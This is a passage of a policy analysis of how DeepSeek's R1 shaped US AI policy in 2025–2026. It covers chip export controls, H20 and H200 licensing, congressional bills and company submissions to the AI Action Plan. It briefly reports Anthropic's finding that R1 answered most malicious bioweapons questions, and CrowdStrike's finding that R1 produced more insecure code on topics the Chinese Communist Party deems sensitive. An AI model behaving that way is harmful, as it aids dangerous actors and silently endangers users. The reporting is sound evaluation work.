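Amodei had called for stricter chip controls a few weeks before R1 came out, and he wrote afterwards that DeepSeek's releases made them even more important. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. He expected American companies to have those chips, and thought US controls, if enforced well, would keep Chinese companies from getting them, since China's own chips were too weak to replace them.

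Amodei wrote that if the United States and China both had powerful AI systems, China could devote more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take the lead. If only the United States and its allies had them, he wrote, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

In his view, DeepSeek's success did not show that the controls had failed. Their purpose was to keep China from getting millions of chips, but DeepSeek reportedly had only tens of thousands. Smugglers would struggle to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth of trade, though they can hide a billion. He wanted the government to ban the H20 as well.

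RAND's researchers put more weight on the government's mistakes in running the controls. Besides the slow ban on the H800, they pointed to TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, which had produced at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies for the Chinese company Huawei. News of a planned ban on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, got out in July 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled the parts until the ban took effect in December. The H20 then undermined the ban because it had plenty of that memory built in. The researchers recommended banning the H20 and giving more money and technical staff to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

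### The case for selling China more chips

Nvidia argued that every chip it could not sell in China added to demand for Huawei's. Sacks had a similar concern about overly strict rules. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, the controls gain the US little time, and money that would have gone to Nvidia funds Huawei's next chip. Huawei could then compete for customers in other countries. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this was probably right over 10 to 15 years, but he thought the decisive period would end by 2030.

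Others thought the controls had already backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that they may be speeding up Chinese AI, and cites DeepSeek's models as a stark example. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) falls between the two camps. It finds that outside constraints pushed DeepSeek into kinds of research that richer companies had neglected, but also that the company needed very advanced chips and got them through gaps in the rules.

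Some statistical evidence suggests that the controls changed how Chinese developers work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts how often developers copied open language-model projects to modify them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing. The comparison with American projects helps to rule out a worldwide surge of interest, but not other changes at the same time in China, where the government was already promoting open software. The study also measures activity, not whether Chinese models became better than they would have been with more chips.

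RAND's researchers answered that developers try to use less computing whether or not they are short of chips. The computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months for twelve years, a reduction of about 262,000-fold, and most of it came before October 2022. They added that if scarcity made developers better, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. This is a weak test, because such start-ups usually lack money and experienced staff too. Their stronger argument is that a company with few chips can try fewer ideas, so scarcity rewards efficiency but slows the experiments that lead to it.

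### What DeepSeek's chip shortage shows

RAND quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang, as calling "the embargo on high-end chips" the company's main constraint. Liang had an interest in getting the controls lifted, but his complaint is believable because DeepSeek had trained V3 on a chip that Nvidia had deliberately slowed.

Liang's account of a severe chip shortage counts against the claim that controls helped DeepSeek, but it does not fit Amodei's account perfectly either. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's resources were not far below those of American companies. If so, R1 provides little evidence of how well controls work when they cause a serious shortage. If Liang was right, DeepSeek came close to the frontier despite such a shortage. Amodei's case therefore depends on the models that came after R1, which he expected to need far more chips.

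The shortage is a bigger problem for Nvidia's argument, at least in the short run. Selling chips to a company whose main problem is a lack of chips helps it immediately, while the benefit Nvidia hopes for, continued Chinese dependence on American technology, comes later and requires Beijing's consent. Huawei was also not ready to replace Nvidia in early 2025. According to RAND, its Ascend 910B performed only 1.2 times as well as the first Ascend 910, while leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. But a shortage of good chips also gives Chinese companies and officials a strong reason to invest in Huawei. Liang's complaint therefore supports Amodei's position on the next few years but is not evidence against Nvidia's forecast for the next fifteen.

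### Race framing without deregulation

Amodei and Sacks both wanted the United States to win a race with China. When critics accused the administration of being too soft on Beijing in October 2025, Sacks replied, "I consider myself to be a China hawk," according to Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). But he and Amodei disagreed about how to win. A country can try to speed up its own companies or slow down its rival's. Nvidia and its allies in government proposed a third approach, keeping China as a customer.

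Export controls also restrict American companies and are expensive for Nvidia, so anyone who believes that rules on American companies always help China should oppose them. Most people who used race framing took a narrower position, opposing rules that slowed only American developers and supporting rules that slowed Chinese developers more.

Amodei argued that export controls could make room for safety rules even in a race with China. He told ChinaTalk that one objection to American AI legislation, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, was "absolutely correct". He proposed widening the American lead with export controls, and suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States could take six months to make its own systems safe.

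The US lead over China never became that long. By CAISI's estimates for 2026, a six-month pause would have used up most or all of it. Amodei could reply that the government did not keep to the controls he wanted. But even with a longer lead, companies could have spent the extra time building faster instead of doing safety work.

### The diffusion rule and the H20

Biden's last major chip rule, the AI diffusion rule, came out on 15 January 2025, five days before R1. It would have sorted countries into three tiers and required licences for many sales of advanced chips and some AI models, according to the risk-intelligence firm Kharon. RAND's researchers welcomed it as a way to deal with smuggling and with Chinese companies building data centres abroad. Nvidia opposed it publicly.

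The Commerce Department withdrew the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and it would have offended dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier. The announcement does not mention DeepSeek. The withdrawal removed a burden on trade with friendly countries, but the bureau added to the pressure on China the same day by warning companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models.

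The H20 restriction looks more like a response to DeepSeek than any other chip decision of 2025 does. Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, complained at his Senate confirmation hearing on 29 January that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's chips to get around the controls. Within days, Amodei and RAND's researchers cited DeepSeek in asking for a ban on the H20. By mid-April the government had moved in that direction and begun to require a licence for H20 sales to China, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion (Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*).

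Nvidia told investors that officials restricted the H20 because they worried the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. The December 2024 memory ban had already made the H20 an obvious gap in the export controls before R1 was released. DeepSeek may have hastened the decision, but the government already had reason to restrict the H20 if it wanted the memory ban to work.

Three months later the administration reversed itself and told Nvidia that it could resume sales, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Lutnick connected the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers to stay hooked on American technology, which was Nvidia's argument. He did not cite DeepSeek as a reason.

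### H200 sales and the rule of November 2026

In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, in return for a share of the revenue. He cited jobs and money for taxpayers and did not mention DeepSeek. The Commerce Department issued its rule in January 2026, requiring exporters to certify that the chips would not serve military users and barring buyers from giving such users remote access.

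John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, brought DeepSeek into the dispute on 28 January 2026, when he wrote to Lutnick about documents his committee had obtained from Nvidia. According to the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on its H800s, and Chinese military bodies had since begun using DeepSeek's models, including in hospitals and mobilisation planning. Moolenaar argued that if Nvidia could not tell that such a customer would end up serving the military, no exporter's certificate was worth much. He wanted the department to enforce the rule strictly, even if that stopped H200 sales to China altogether.

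The letter acknowledges that DeepSeek had been on no American blacklist and that Nvidia had given it standard support for a commercial partner. It does not mention that a certificate cannot keep DeepSeek's models from the Chinese military, which can download the published weights without buying anything from the company. Strict checks on chip buyers can limit how much computing the military gets, but not which models it runs.

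Officials did not follow his advice. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence records for chips made by Nvidia and its American competitor AMD. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. For Nvidia alone, officials approved the sale of 580,000 chips under the revenue-sharing plan, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), which quotes the Washington Post. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of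 BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

The approved total is more than seventeen times the 50,000 chips that analysts attributed to DeepSeek, and not far below the millions that Amodei had wanted to keep from China. Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China's government required its own import licences, and that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026. By then Chinese chips had taken much of the market. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia said in November it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter. At $20,000 each, the price Amodei had assumed for similar chips, those sales would amount to about 120,000 chips, roughly a fifth of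 the Nvidia chips approved.

By late 2026, the plan to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips was not working well. Nvidia can argue that years of controls had driven China to build its own chip industry, as the company had warned. Its critics can reply that permission to sell did not win the market back because Beijing preferred Chinese suppliers.

The administration then tightened the rules on renting computing power from data centres abroad, which Chinese companies can do without importing chips. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, a data centre needs a licence to use advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,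 because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt from this requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not name DeepSeek.

In its report on DeepSeek nineteen months earlier, Moolenaar's committee had asked for controls on remote access and closer checks on exports to places such as Singapore. But Biden's diffusion rule had addressed the same problems before R1 came out. The new rule stems at least as much from that older worry about chips reaching China through other countries as from DeepSeek.

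### Measures against DeepSeek itself

The House Select Committee on the CCP published its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on 16 April 2025 with the support of the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. The report accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and using restricted chips. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), overstated some of this. It claims that DeepSeek manipulates more than 85% of its responses, but that figure applies only to politically sensitive topics. It also suggests that DeepSeek may have evaded export controls to get over 60,000 Nvidia chips, though about 50,000 of those were types that Nvidia had at some point been free to sell to China.

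The House Select Committee's report recommended restricting the H20, which the government had just done (Mintz, *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*, 2025). The committee also asked for more money for BIS, rewards for people who report smuggling, and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models. The H20 restriction lasted three months, and the remote-access controls the committee wanted came after a year and a half.

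Hawley's bill was much broader. It would have banned trade in AI technology with China, joint research with Chinese companies and American investment in Chinese AI, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), which presents the bill as a response to DeepSeek. TechInformed (2025) reported that downloading R1 would have become illegal, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. This would have burdened American developers far more than anything in Order 14110. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, objected that the bill would damage the American technical dominance it was supposed to protect. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day Hawley introduced it, and it had gone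 no further by June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025).

Bans on government devices had more success. Texas barred DeepSeek's app from state devices on 31 January 2025, and other states and several federal agencies followed within weeks. In February, House Democrat Josh Gottheimer and House Republican Darin LaHood proposed a ban for the whole federal government. Congress did not pass their bill in 2025, but the annual defence law that Trump signed that December ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

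Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025 to turn their proposed purchasing ban into law. Under the bill, a federal council would list AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies could not buy or use them without an exemption. Neither chamber had passed it by the end of the year.

The case for banning the app is simpler than the case for banning the model, because a copy of R1 on an American server need not send any data to China. Moolenaar's letter of January 2026 cites a different danger, which the security company CrowdStrike found when it ran R1 on its own machines and asked it to write code. R1 was up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe security flaws when a request touched on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as the Uyghurs. CrowdStrike could not tell why, and the effect may be an accident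 of training rather than sabotage. American companies were still free to build on Chinese models, and Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to begin restricting the models in parts of the private economy too.

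## What companies and campaigners asked for in March 2025

While members of Congress drafted bans on Chinese models, the White House was collecting advice on the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered on 23 January. Its public call for comments closed on 15 March 2025 and drew more than 10,000 responses. American AI companies used it to say what they wanted from the new government, and several cited DeepSeek as a reason.

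### How the White House put the question

The White House's science office issued the call for comments on 6 February through the National Science Foundation. Respondents could write up to 15 pages on any AI policy. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025) suggests about twenty topics, including chips, energy, open-source development, intellectual property, export controls and "risks, regulation and governance".

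On regulation, however, officials had already made up their minds. They wanted a plan to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". They also wrote that Biden's order had "hampered" companies by restricting AI development and deployment, although the main thing it required of developers was reporting on very large models. People who thought the rules were too weak could still respond, but they would be disputing the premise of the question.

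The text does not mention DeepSeek or China, even though the foundation submitted it for publication a week after Sacks used R1 to defend the revocation. Companies that brought up DeepSeek did so unprompted.

### OpenAI's reading of R1

OpenAI sent in a 15-page submission on 13 March. In the introduction, Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, wrote that R1 was noteworthy "as a gauge of the state of this competition" rather than for its capabilities, which were "at best on par with several US models". He said it showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

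The evidence supports "not wide", at least for models on the market, since R1 was about four months behind. "Narrowing" is harder to establish from one release. It was a reasonable description in March 2025 because the lags had been longer in earlier years, but OpenAI had not yet released its stronger o3.

Lehane listed four advantages for China. Its government can quickly marshal money, energy and talent, and can press countries that depend on its Belt and Road infrastructure programme to use its AI. He argued that China also benefits from American state laws and from copyright rules in democratic countries. OpenAI wanted relief from those laws and rules for itself.

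### From DeepSeek to state laws

OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in American states by early March. It argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so complying would slow American companies and help their Chinese competitors. OpenAI said the American lead was too small to risk this. It proposed exempting companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they volunteered to work with a federal office on testing and security. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that only Congress can override state laws. Whether Congress should do so became the subject of a long fight.

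The point about enforcement is fair. California would struggle to fine a company in Hangzhou over a model anyone can download, although it could regulate an American business that built a product on that model.

The figure of 781 is much weaker evidence, because it covers proposals on any subject connected with AI, and most state bills never pass. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the one measure OpenAI named, California's SB 1047, in September 2024. Colorado had passed a law on high-risk AI systems, but it was not due to take effect until 2026, according to Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). State laws of this kind therefore cannot explain how DeepSeek caught up.

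OpenAI's argument is better understood as a forecast that state laws would become a burden later. That could be right, but R1 is not evidence for it, and OpenAI did not estimate how long any of the bills would delay an American developer.

### From DeepSeek to copyright

Fair use is an American legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Courts had not settled whether it covers the training of AI models, and OpenAI was defending lawsuits from newspapers and authors. Its argument to the White House had four steps:

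1. DeepSeek shows that the American lead is "far from guaranteed".
2. Chinese developers will train on whatever data they can get, including copyrighted works.
3. If American companies lose fair use while Chinese developers keep "unfettered access to data", then "the race for AI is effectively over" and America loses.
4. The government should therefore protect fair use.

The second step is plausible. DeepSeek has said that V3 learned from web pages and e-books, and it is unlikely to have licensed them all. The third step is the weakest, because R1 narrowed the gap while American companies were also training on the public internet. Lehane himself wrote that China "already likely has access to all the same data". R1's advance over V3 also came mostly from reinforcement learning and did not depend on a larger body of training text.

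OpenAI also did not discuss paying for data. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* calls it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if its companies had to license their data. Google gave a more practical reason for fair use, saying that negotiating with data owners is slow and unpredictable. That is a serious objection to licensing, particularly for small companies, but it does not depend on competition with China.

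OpenAI's requests were milder than its warning. It asked officials to weigh in on lawsuits where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk, to resist stricter copyright rules abroad, to monitor how much data American companies could use, and to release more government data.

### From DeepSeek to limits on Chinese models

Lehane compared DeepSeek to Huawei and called it "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He warned that Beijing could order the company to hand over user data or manipulate its models to cause harm. He cited no evidence that the state controlled DeepSeek, though Chinese law could compel a private company too. Running R1 on American servers would remove the data risk, but a manipulated model would be dangerous wherever it ran. There is therefore a reasonable case for keeping untested Chinese models out of power grids and other critical infrastructure.

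Press reports made OpenAI's request sound broader than it was. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls on Trump to eliminate restrictions on the AI industry* (2025) reported that the company had asked the government to consider banning models from DeepSeek and other Chinese firms. The request concerned data centres in what OpenAI called Tier I countries, the most trusted group in its revised version of Biden's diffusion rule. OpenAI wrote that security requirements there "could include" a ban on Chinese equipment and on "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear whether OpenAI meant all Chinese models or only those with such faults, but in neither case was it proposing to stop Americans from downloading R1.

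OpenAI had a commercial interest in any such limits, since R1 cost a small fraction of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview. In GZERO Media's *Inside the fight to shape Trump’s AI policy*, Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, called OpenAI's use of DeepSeek in its argument a "competitive play". Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies agreed that the company was using national security to pursue commercial goals.

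### What other companies took from R1

Anthropic cited R1 to argue for more government testing. Anthropic (2025) reported in its submission of 6 March that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questions were plainly malicious. The company did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct threat to national security, but said a later model might be. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the testing body in the Commerce Department that later became CAISI, and to develop security tests for foreign and domestic models. It also thought developers should have to test their own models if evidence of critical risks emerged.

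Testing would have told officials about such weak safeguards, but it could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing the model.

Anthropic also asked for controls on the H20 chip and more money for export enforcement. It wrote that existing controls had "effectively constrained" China and similar rivals from making significant advances in AI, a claim that is hard to reconcile with R1. Anthropic did not ask for relief from state laws or help with copyright.

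Google requested much the same as OpenAI without mentioning DeepSeek. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) says only that the American lead "is not assured", and the only specific concern it raises about China is the growing number of American patents held there. The company asked for copyright exceptions for training and for Congress to override state laws on frontier models. It also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. On chips, its position was closer to Nvidia's than to Anthropic's, and it complained that Biden's diffusion rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies.

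Meta was worried about limits on its open-weight Llama models. In a passage quoted by Platformer, it wrote that export controls on such models would allow "Chinese companies like DeepSeek to set the AI standard on which the world builds". R1 supports this better than it supports OpenAI's claims about state laws. If American companies stopped publishing weights, developers who wanted them could turn to DeepSeek, whose model downloads rose steeply in 2025. But publishing weights also helps China. DeepSeek built some of its smaller reasoning models on Llama, and researchers had used Llama for Chinese military applications, which Meta did not mention. Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use.

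Andreessen Horowitz made the most direct link between DeepSeek and regulation. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* that R1 had shown how "failing to prioritize competitiveness" could slow American development and let other countries catch up. They wanted the federal government, not the states, to regulate AI models, and to punish harmful uses instead of setting rules for development. They also asked the federal government to clarify that copyright law allows training, and to give start-ups access to computing power through a new national institute.

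On 4 February, a16z had explained its reasoning more fully in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025). Perault argued that start-ups with no lawyers would have to take engineers off product work to comply with differing state laws. He said American products would then get worse and users would turn to foreign ones, and that DeepSeek showed this was "our current reality". The worry about small companies is credible, but Americans downloaded DeepSeek's app because it was free and good. Perault named no American start-up that state rules on model development had held back. In a later post, *A policy blueprint for US investment in AI talent and infrastructure*, the firm used DeepSeek to argue for public spending on research, training and infrastructure.

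Supporters of open models outside the big companies tended to see DeepSeek as an example to follow. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, said that DeepSeek's openness had made it a preferred choice for many African developers, according to Just Security. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, wanted freedom from restrictions and also recommended funding several types of institution to build a "truly open ecosystem" in the United States (Ai2, 2025). One co-author of Ai2's comment was also working on what he called the American DeepSeek Project. He says in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that American companies see little business value in releasing open models, and that academics may soon have no fully open model near the frontier to study.

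| Respondent | Names DeepSeek? | What DeepSeek is said to prove | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | The US lead is small and shrinking | Relief from state laws; fair use; limits on Chinese models in trusted data centres |
| Anthropic | Yes | The government needs to test models quickly | Keep the AI Safety Institute; restrict the H20 |
| Google | No | Nothing | Override state laws on frontier models; fair use; lighter chip rules |
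| Meta | Yes | China will set the standard if the US restricts open models | No export controls on open models; fair use by executive order |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes | Neglecting competitiveness lets rivals catch up | Federal rules in place of state ones; clarity on copyright; computing for start-ups |
| Center for Data Innovation | Yes | Open models win users abroad | No undue restrictions on open models |

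Some of these requests conflicted. OpenAI wanted to remove the diffusion rule's limits on how much computing power each country could buy, while Anthropic wanted to reduce the number of chips that countries outside the top tier could order without review. Both companies had used R1 to show how serious the competition with China was.

### What campaigners, publishers and think tanks argued

Many nonprofit groups accepted that the United States should lead in AI but disagreed with the companies about what that required. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, wanted the country to stay at the forefront while keeping powerful systems reliable and "under human control" (ARI 2025). The Center for AI Policy, a safety group, proposed drills in which developers would have to respond to simulated emergencies, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Researchers at Georgetown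 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wanted protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a way for people to challenge harmful decisions made with AI.

Civil liberties groups were more concerned about how institutions were already using AI, a problem that doesn't depend on the size of the US lead over China. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told GZERO Media that automating important decisions about people was "reckless and dangerous". She criticised technology companies for ignoring the risks in housing, employment and immigration. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned against rushing ineffective tools into government and wanted independent oversight of AI in national security.

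Groups outside the industry commonly framed AI policy as a race with China. The Center for Democracy & Technology said that restricting open models would "cede leadership" to foreign adversaries. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that the United States release versions of Chinese open models with the censorship removed. The Open Markets Institute, by contrast, accused the White House of equating innovation with protecting Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple in its *Open Markets Proposes Alternative to the OSTP's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*.

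Publishers and performers objected most strongly to the copyright requests. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, wanted AI companies to negotiate licences. More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, signed a letter saying that AI companies could pay for what they used, as every other industry does.

### Counting the responses

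The government published 10,068 responses in April, after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that had submitted its own recommendations, used AI to extract proposals from all of them. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributes 9,313, or about 93%, to individuals. About 95% of these concerned copyright, and many discussed the effects on artists. Over 90% were very short and negative, with no detailed proposals.

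The companies' copyright request therefore conflicted with most of the public responses. People who feared for their work had more reason to write than people who were content, so the count cannot be read as an opinion poll.

The institute judged 721 submissions from organisations most likely to contain substantial ideas, and found 4,784 recommendations in the responses. It grouped these by subject, some under more than one. Infrastructure had 1,129 recommendations, security 721, evidence about AI's risks 605, export controls 194 and open-source AI 156. Most of those on export controls aimed to make the controls stronger or more effective. Compared with other organisations, frontier developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

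*AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, examines the 755 responses that did not come from individuals. It found the organisations split between those that shared the administration's focus on innovation and those that wanted more federal safeguards. Just Security found concern about China's progress in nearly all the submissions it compared, but these came from a small selection of prominent organisations. Neither analysis reports how many respondents cited DeepSeek.

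A broader study suggests that companies support their requests with less evidence than other groups do. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the sources cited. In comments of equal length, civil society groups and universities cited about 2.3 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. These counts don't measure the quality of the sources or the arguments. OpenAI's submission, for example, cites a news article for the number of state bills but no source for its claim that such laws, or copyright, would give China the lead.

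### Requests older than R1

OpenAI (2025) said in its announcement that most of its proposals came from the Economic Blueprint it had published on 13 January, a week before R1 was released. The exceptions were its copyright proposals, which updated the Blueprint. DeepSeek may have changed how OpenAI argued for relief from state laws, but it did not give the company the idea. It could have had more influence on the copyright proposals, although the lawsuits were an equally good reason to revise those.

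Meta had defended open models long before R1. In comments to the Commerce Department a year earlier, Meta (2024) argued that they spared developers prohibitive costs, helped poorer countries and improved government services. In 2025 it called them essential to winning the race against China. Anthropic's results on biological weapons were new, but it already had a testing agreement with the AI Safety Institute, and Amodei had called for tighter chip controls before R1 came out. Marc Andreessen had also used fear of China to argue against AI safety rules well before his firm could cite DeepSeek.

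R1 could still provide new evidence for opinions that companies and campaigners already held. It strengthened Meta's warning about open models, because it had attracted users, and Anthropic's case for testing, because it had answered dangerous questions. It added little to the case against state laws or copyright limits, since neither had kept American companies from building the models that R1 was trying to match. The White House took up open models and model testing in its July plan but left out copyright.

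## What the AI Action Plan took from DeepSeek

Trump released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after companies told the White House what they thought R1 proved. The plan does not name DeepSeek, so any influence has to be inferred from provisions that would have had little purpose before Americans were using a Chinese model, from the timing of the drafting, and from what the drafters wrote and said elsewhere.

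The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is 23 pages long and groups its recommendations to federal agencies under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Three officials signed the introduction: David Sacks; Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and national security adviser; and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The plan has no legal force of its own. Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who led the drafting, counted more than 90 recommendations and pointed out that none of them uses the word "shall".

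### A race that America is leading

The AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its introduction compares this race to the space race. Yet the plan refers to China in only three places. It calls for evaluations of Chinese models, contrasts America's stagnant energy capacity with China's fast-growing grid, and complains that Chinese companies are trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Elsewhere it refers to "adversaries", "rivals" and "competitors".

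The AI Action Plan describes the United States as the current world leader in data centre construction, chip performance and models. In January Sacks had put the American lead at three to six months, and in March OpenAI had called it small and shrinking. The plan does not estimate the lead or discuss whether it is growing. It implies that rivals are close behind when it says the dangers of American frontier models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future". Calling the United States the leader does not contradict Sacks's estimate of a lead of a few months. But the plan bases its case for urgency on what the leader would gain. Its introduction argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages.

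In January Sacks cited a small lead as a reason to remove rules, and in July he signed a plan that treats American leadership as something to maintain by removing rules. If a narrow lead and a comfortable one both support the same policy, no measurement of the lead can count against it, which makes the case for deregulation harder to test. The size of the lead should affect how much risk a government accepts to protect it, even if, as a defender could argue, any lead is worth protecting. The plan doesn't address how much risk to accept.

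Ball himself had doubts about the race framing. In *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast recorded on his last day at the White House, he said that politicians would eventually have to do better than "China, China, China". He thought both parties fell back on China because they could not agree on anything else about AI. If he is right, the plan's opening reflects what a divided coalition could accept at least as much as it reflects an assessment of Chinese technology.

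### Who wrote the plan, and when

A week after the plan's release, Kratsios discussed it at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In the transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (CSIS, 2025), he recalls that Trump's advisers worked on an executive order during the transition and debated whether to produce another AI strategy. He appears to mean Executive Order 14179, which commissioned the plan. The transition ended on the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have given them the idea for a new strategy.

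Ball joined OSTP in the spring from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He describes the work in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He had done most of the research before he took the job, and by late April he had a draft about 75% similar to the published text. To keep the whole government from commenting on everything, he then sent each agency only the passages that concerned it and ran between 20 and 40 negotiations in parallel. He used AI to predict the agencies' objections. He found a small number of the roughly 10,000 public comments extremely useful, and gave an example about electricity for data centres.

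Much of the plan came from Ball's earlier research, so his writing from January is the best evidence of what DeepSeek contributed. R1 did not surprise him. In *Novus Ordo Seclorum* (Ball, 2025), an essay of 30 January, he recalled predicting in September 2024 that a Chinese laboratory would reproduce o1 within a few months. He called V3's efficiency "about on trend", as Amodei had.

In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, Ball (2025) argued that R1 exposed two weaknesses in American policy. The country depended on one company, Meta, for frontier open-weight models, and state legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills that could create conflicting rules. The AI Action Plan addresses both weaknesses.

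After the launch, Ball explained the plan at length without giving DeepSeek any credit for it. In The Cognitive Revolution's long podcast interview, *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he brought up the company to illustrate how China's bureaucracy adopts AI: Beijing issues a directive, and local officials tick a box to show they have used DeepSeek for something. Ball did not mention the company to Statecraft, and Kratsios did not mention it at CSIS. These omissions are weak evidence, since neither Statecraft nor CSIS asked about DeepSeek and officials like to present a policy as their own idea. Still, both men had natural occasions to describe the plan as an answer to R1 if they thought of it that way.

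### Open-weight models

The case for open models is the part of the plan easiest to trace to something its drafter, Ball, wrote about DeepSeek. The White House gives three practical reasons for supporting these models: start-ups can adapt them without depending on a single supplier, businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics need a model's weights to run rigorous experiments. Ball had given very similar reasons in his January essay on R1. He also called open models a possible source of "soft power" in that essay, and the White House says in the plan that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research.

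Official support for open models predated R1, though. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who had co-written Ai2's comment on the plan, pointed out in Interconnects that a Commerce Department agency had published a report favourable to open models under Biden. But according to Ball, the annual defence law almost included the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill that would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of frontier open-weight models. After R1, such a ban would have left developers who wanted an open frontier model with mostly Chinese options. The plan lets developers decide whether to publish their models' weights.

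The measures themselves are modest:

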